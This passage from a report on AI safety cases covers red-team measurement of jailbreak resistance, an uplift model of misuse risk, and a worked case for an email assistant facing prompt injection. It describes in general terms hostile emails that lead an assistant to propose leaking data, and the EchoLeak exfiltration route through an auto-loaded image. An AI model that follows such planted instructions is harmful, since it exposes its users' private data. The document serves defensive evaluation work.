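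The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, documents evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are together sufficient. The first step turns a usage rule such as "users are not allowed to use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement that "safeguards must prevent users from being able to" do so. A company therefore can't meet the requirement just by writing the rule into its terms of service. The institute also wants outsiders to gather or assess the evidence and to review the final justification, but it doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient.

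### From red-team results to an estimate of risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a complete case for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, its assistant could help a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The top claim is that the assistant with its safeguards doesn't raise the expected harm by more than a threshold, *T*. Three claims support it:

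- The assistant could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- With the safeguards and certain procedures in place, the added risk from that route stays below *T*.
- The safeguards stay in place and remain effective for as long as the product is available.

The developer puts most of its effort into supporting the second claim. Experts write a representative list of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer records how much time each member spends getting past the safeguards to have one request fulfilled, two requests fulfilled, and so on. Constant account bans would make the results erratic, so instead of banning members, the developer tells them when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round a ban.

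The time measurements then enter what Clymer and colleagues call an *uplift model*. For each situation it calculates

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. If getting past the safeguards takes *E* weeks, an attacker needs *t* + *E* weeks to reach the chance of success they would have had after *t* weeks without safeguards, and some attackers give up before then.

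Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year try to cause the harm. Half give up after 4 weeks and half after 12, and the safeguards double the time each stage takes. An attacker who persists for 12 weeks then gets as far as they would in 6 weeks with an unprotected assistant.

| Situation | Chance of success after 4 weeks | Chance after 12 weeks | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 2% | 1 |
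| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 4% | 2 |

The safeguarded assistant adds one success a year to the one that would have happened anyway. If each success did $10 million of damage, the added risk would be $10 million a year, which the developer can compare with *T*.

A universal jailbreak would reduce the extra time to almost nothing, and the number of successes would rise towards six. This would take time, because attackers would still need weeks of work. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to pass *T* after all the safeguards had failed. The developer they describe promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month. It keeps a red team and a bounty programme running to detect such a failure in time.

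The model's inputs are much less certain than its arithmetic. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make them all cautious. Expert judgement is the main evidence that the list of requests is representative and that the estimates of attackers' persistence are cautious. The claim that the developer will respond within a month is based on the developer's own policy. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the example, the AI Security Institute says it wants thresholds that connect measurements to decisions, but developers still have to choose *T*.

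The approach also works best for slow harms. Clymer and colleagues say the case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious damage. One malicious email can make an assistant leak a file in seconds, so a promise to fix the assistant within a month gives its user very little protection.

### A short case for the email assistant

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to claim that *hostile emails will cause no more than two leaks of private data a year*. It might support this with four claims.

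1. Data can leave the company through the assistant only in an email. The evidence is a map of the product, a review of its code and a record of its network connections.
2. A fixed program holds every email to an unfamiliar address until the user approves it. The evidence is a proof about the program, and failed attempts to get round it.
3. Few hostile emails get the assistant to propose a leak, and users reject most of the proposals. The evidence is an adaptive attack test and a trial with employees.
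4. Nobody changes the model, the tools or the permissions without repeating the tests. The evidence is the vendor's release records.

The third claim needs numbers. Imagine that testers got the assistant to propose a leak with 6 of 300 emails, and that employees in the trial approved 10 of 200 such proposals. If the company expects 1,000 hostile emails a year, the estimate is

> 1,000 × 2% × 5% = 1 leak a year

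That is within the limit of two. But the samples are small, and at the 95% upper limits of the two rates, about 4% and 8%, there would be roughly three leaks. The company would need larger tests or a stricter approval process to make the claim with much confidence. The leak estimates also depend on how many hostile emails arrive, which no test can establish. If the number were 10,000, the estimates would be ten times as high.

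The first claim is the weakest. The other three are of little use if it is false, and the evidence for it is that nobody has found another way for data to leave. If data left through an automatically loaded image, as in EchoLeak, no approval box would appear and the estimate of one leak a year would be meaningless.

The company could strengthen this claim by routing all the assistant's network traffic through one checkpoint that allows connections only to approved destinations. Testers would then need to examine the checkpoint and the destinations rather than every feature of the product. This would include finding out what each destination does with the data it receives, since EchoLeak's data left through an approved site.

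A chain of claims is also less certain than any one of them. If the company were 95% sure of each of the four claims and they were independent, it could be only 81% sure of all four. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this calculation to a seven-part fragment of a case about cyberattacks and found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubt that anyone can reach such confidence in judgements about future events. Confidence falls less if several independent lines of evidence support the same claim, for example a firewall and an approval box that would each stop the leak alone.

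### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who set out to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Critics of safety cases often point to the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. He said in a speech that the actual safety case "missed obvious risks" and belonged to a culture of "paper safety" (Haddon-Cave, 2017). His review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to draw attention to what might go wrong.

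*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, prefers rules that tell developers which process to follow. In the mailing list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that a required process avoids the bias because the developer doesn't choose which information to give the regulator (Leveson, 2014).

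Leveson's remedy would be difficult to apply to AI products at present. A regulator could require a vendor to run a fixed set of attacks, but such tests badly overstate robustness. If it required adaptive attacks instead, the vendor would still choose the attackers and decide when they had tried hard enough, and both choices are highly susceptible to confirmation bias. Her proposal would work better for requirements that leave little to judgement, such as reporting every attempt and every version tested.

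Supporters of safety cases mostly accept the criticism and propose changes to the process. Hawkins recommends that engineers stop after developing each level of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, and deal with them before continuing. Barrett and colleagues want outside "safety-case red-teamers" whose job is to find *defeaters*, meaning doubts that could undermine the case. The study of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues supports using outsiders, since they found weaknesses that most of the developers had missed.

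Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have adopted safety cases but neglected the engineering behind them. They object to calling a system safe on the grounds that tests just before release found nothing wrong. Engineers trust an aircraft engine largely because of decisions they made while designing it, and tests are one part of the argument. For the email assistant, keeping the sending function away from untrusted text would count for more than another thousand failed attacks. The paper also reports an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

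Nobody has shown that these improvements work. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who are researchers in the field, found that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor and that the worry about confirmation bias is credible. They add that most safety activities lack such evidence too, so the useful comparison is with the alternatives. A safety case still has a modest practical benefit for a buyer, because it puts the vendor's assumptions in writing, where an outsider can challenge them.

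### What official bodies ask for

The most direct legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life (*Article 15*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the text at activeMind.legal. The article lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't name prompt injection, but planting an instruction in an email seems to fit its general description of an attack.

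These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment or credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. An ordinary email assistant falls into neither group, so its vendor will usually have no duties under Article 15. That could change if an employer used the assistant to screen job applications.

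"Appropriate" will remain vague until standards bodies define it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, counts only one published standard that gives companies a presumption of compliance, and it concerns quality management. The rest are still in development, including a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, which the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA mentions in its non-binding guide. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, separates yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a report on robustness testing, from those that need judgement, such as whether the testing was thorough.

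The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but set no required level of performance. According to the European Parliament briefing, the European Commission has not yet asked for standards on these models and instead refers companies to a code of practice.

NIST's guidance in the United States is voluntary. Its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning defines common terms for attacks and defences, and covers indirect prompt injection and agents. A January 2025 NIST technical post on agent hijacking recommends adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each kind of task. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft, covers how to test for and manage misuse risks, with appendices on chemical and biological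 misuse and on cyberattacks. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* is also voluntary, and covers an AI system from its design to the end of its life.

The White House accord of September 2026 focuses on companies' internal controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of these controls might confirm that a company ran its planned attack tests and acted on the results. This would make the company's claims more credible, but it would not show that a product withstands attack.

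None of these bodies sets a maximum attack success rate, and the White House standards have not appeared yet. A useful limit would also have to specify the attackers' skill and knowledge, the number of attempts and the judge, since a vendor could otherwise meet a 1% limit by using weak attackers. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard comes closest to a pass mark, but it covers only known jailbreaks and their combinations. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It recommends shared benchmarks and separate results for each product version that has different safeguards.

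### Grades of evidence

A buyer can ask for stronger evidence when a failure would cause more harm. A fixed benchmark and a reasonable adaptive test by the vendor may be enough for a chatbot that suggests recipes and has no access to private data. For an assistant that can send company files to strangers, the buyer should want a tested proof about the sending function and independent attacks on everything the proof doesn't cover.

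Even a good benchmark supports only a limited claim about security. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026), a public testing framework, includes a jailbreak test with 25 cases and a model as judge. *AVISE* reports that the judge was right 92% of the time, so it would misjudge about two cases in a typical run, and recommends running the test several times. Even if the judge made no mistakes, a perfect score on a single run would be compatible with similar attacks succeeding up to 11% of the time.

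Some evidence also goes out of date sooner than other evidence. If a vendor replaces the model, earlier attack results may no longer hold. A proof that assumes the model may do anything an attacker wants still holds after the replacement, but adding a tool with its own internet connection could invalidate it immediately.

The table ranks evidence from weakest to strongest. The last two grades are available only for harms that someone can define exactly and a fixed program can prevent. Claims about jailbreaks usually have to rest on the first four grades.

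| Evidence | Claim it supports | What the vendor must disclose | What makes it expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed fixed benchmark | This version resists these known attacks | Version, date, number of runs, judge's error rate, and results with the defence off | A new version; a kind of attack missing from the benchmark; training on the test cases |
| Adaptive test by the vendor | Attackers with this knowledge and budget succeeded this often | Threat model, attempts and successes in each scenario, ordinary tasks completed, and whether the defence trained against the same attackers | A new version, tool or permission; a better attack method |
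| Independent adaptive test of the whole product | Outsiders who tried to break this configuration succeeded this often | All of the above, plus who paid, what access and time the testers had, and any results the vendor disputes | A new version, tool or permission; a better attack method; a change of default settings |
| Long-running open attack | Skilled people with a good reason to try have found no practical attack in this period | How the defence works, the rewards, how many people made serious attempts, and every break and repair | A change to the defence or model, which restarts the clock; a new technique; the end of the rewards, after which the record stops growing |
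| Security proof | In the formal model, no attacker in the stated class can cause the stated harm | The definitions, assumptions, labels and policies, and a proof that others can check | A tool, memory or data source that the formal model omits; an attacker with powers that the proof excludes |
| Security proof with tested assumptions | The guarantee probably holds for this configuration of the real product | All of the above, plus how testers tried to violate each assumption and what happened | A change to the monitor, labels, permissions, memory or tools; a newly discovered way for data to get out |
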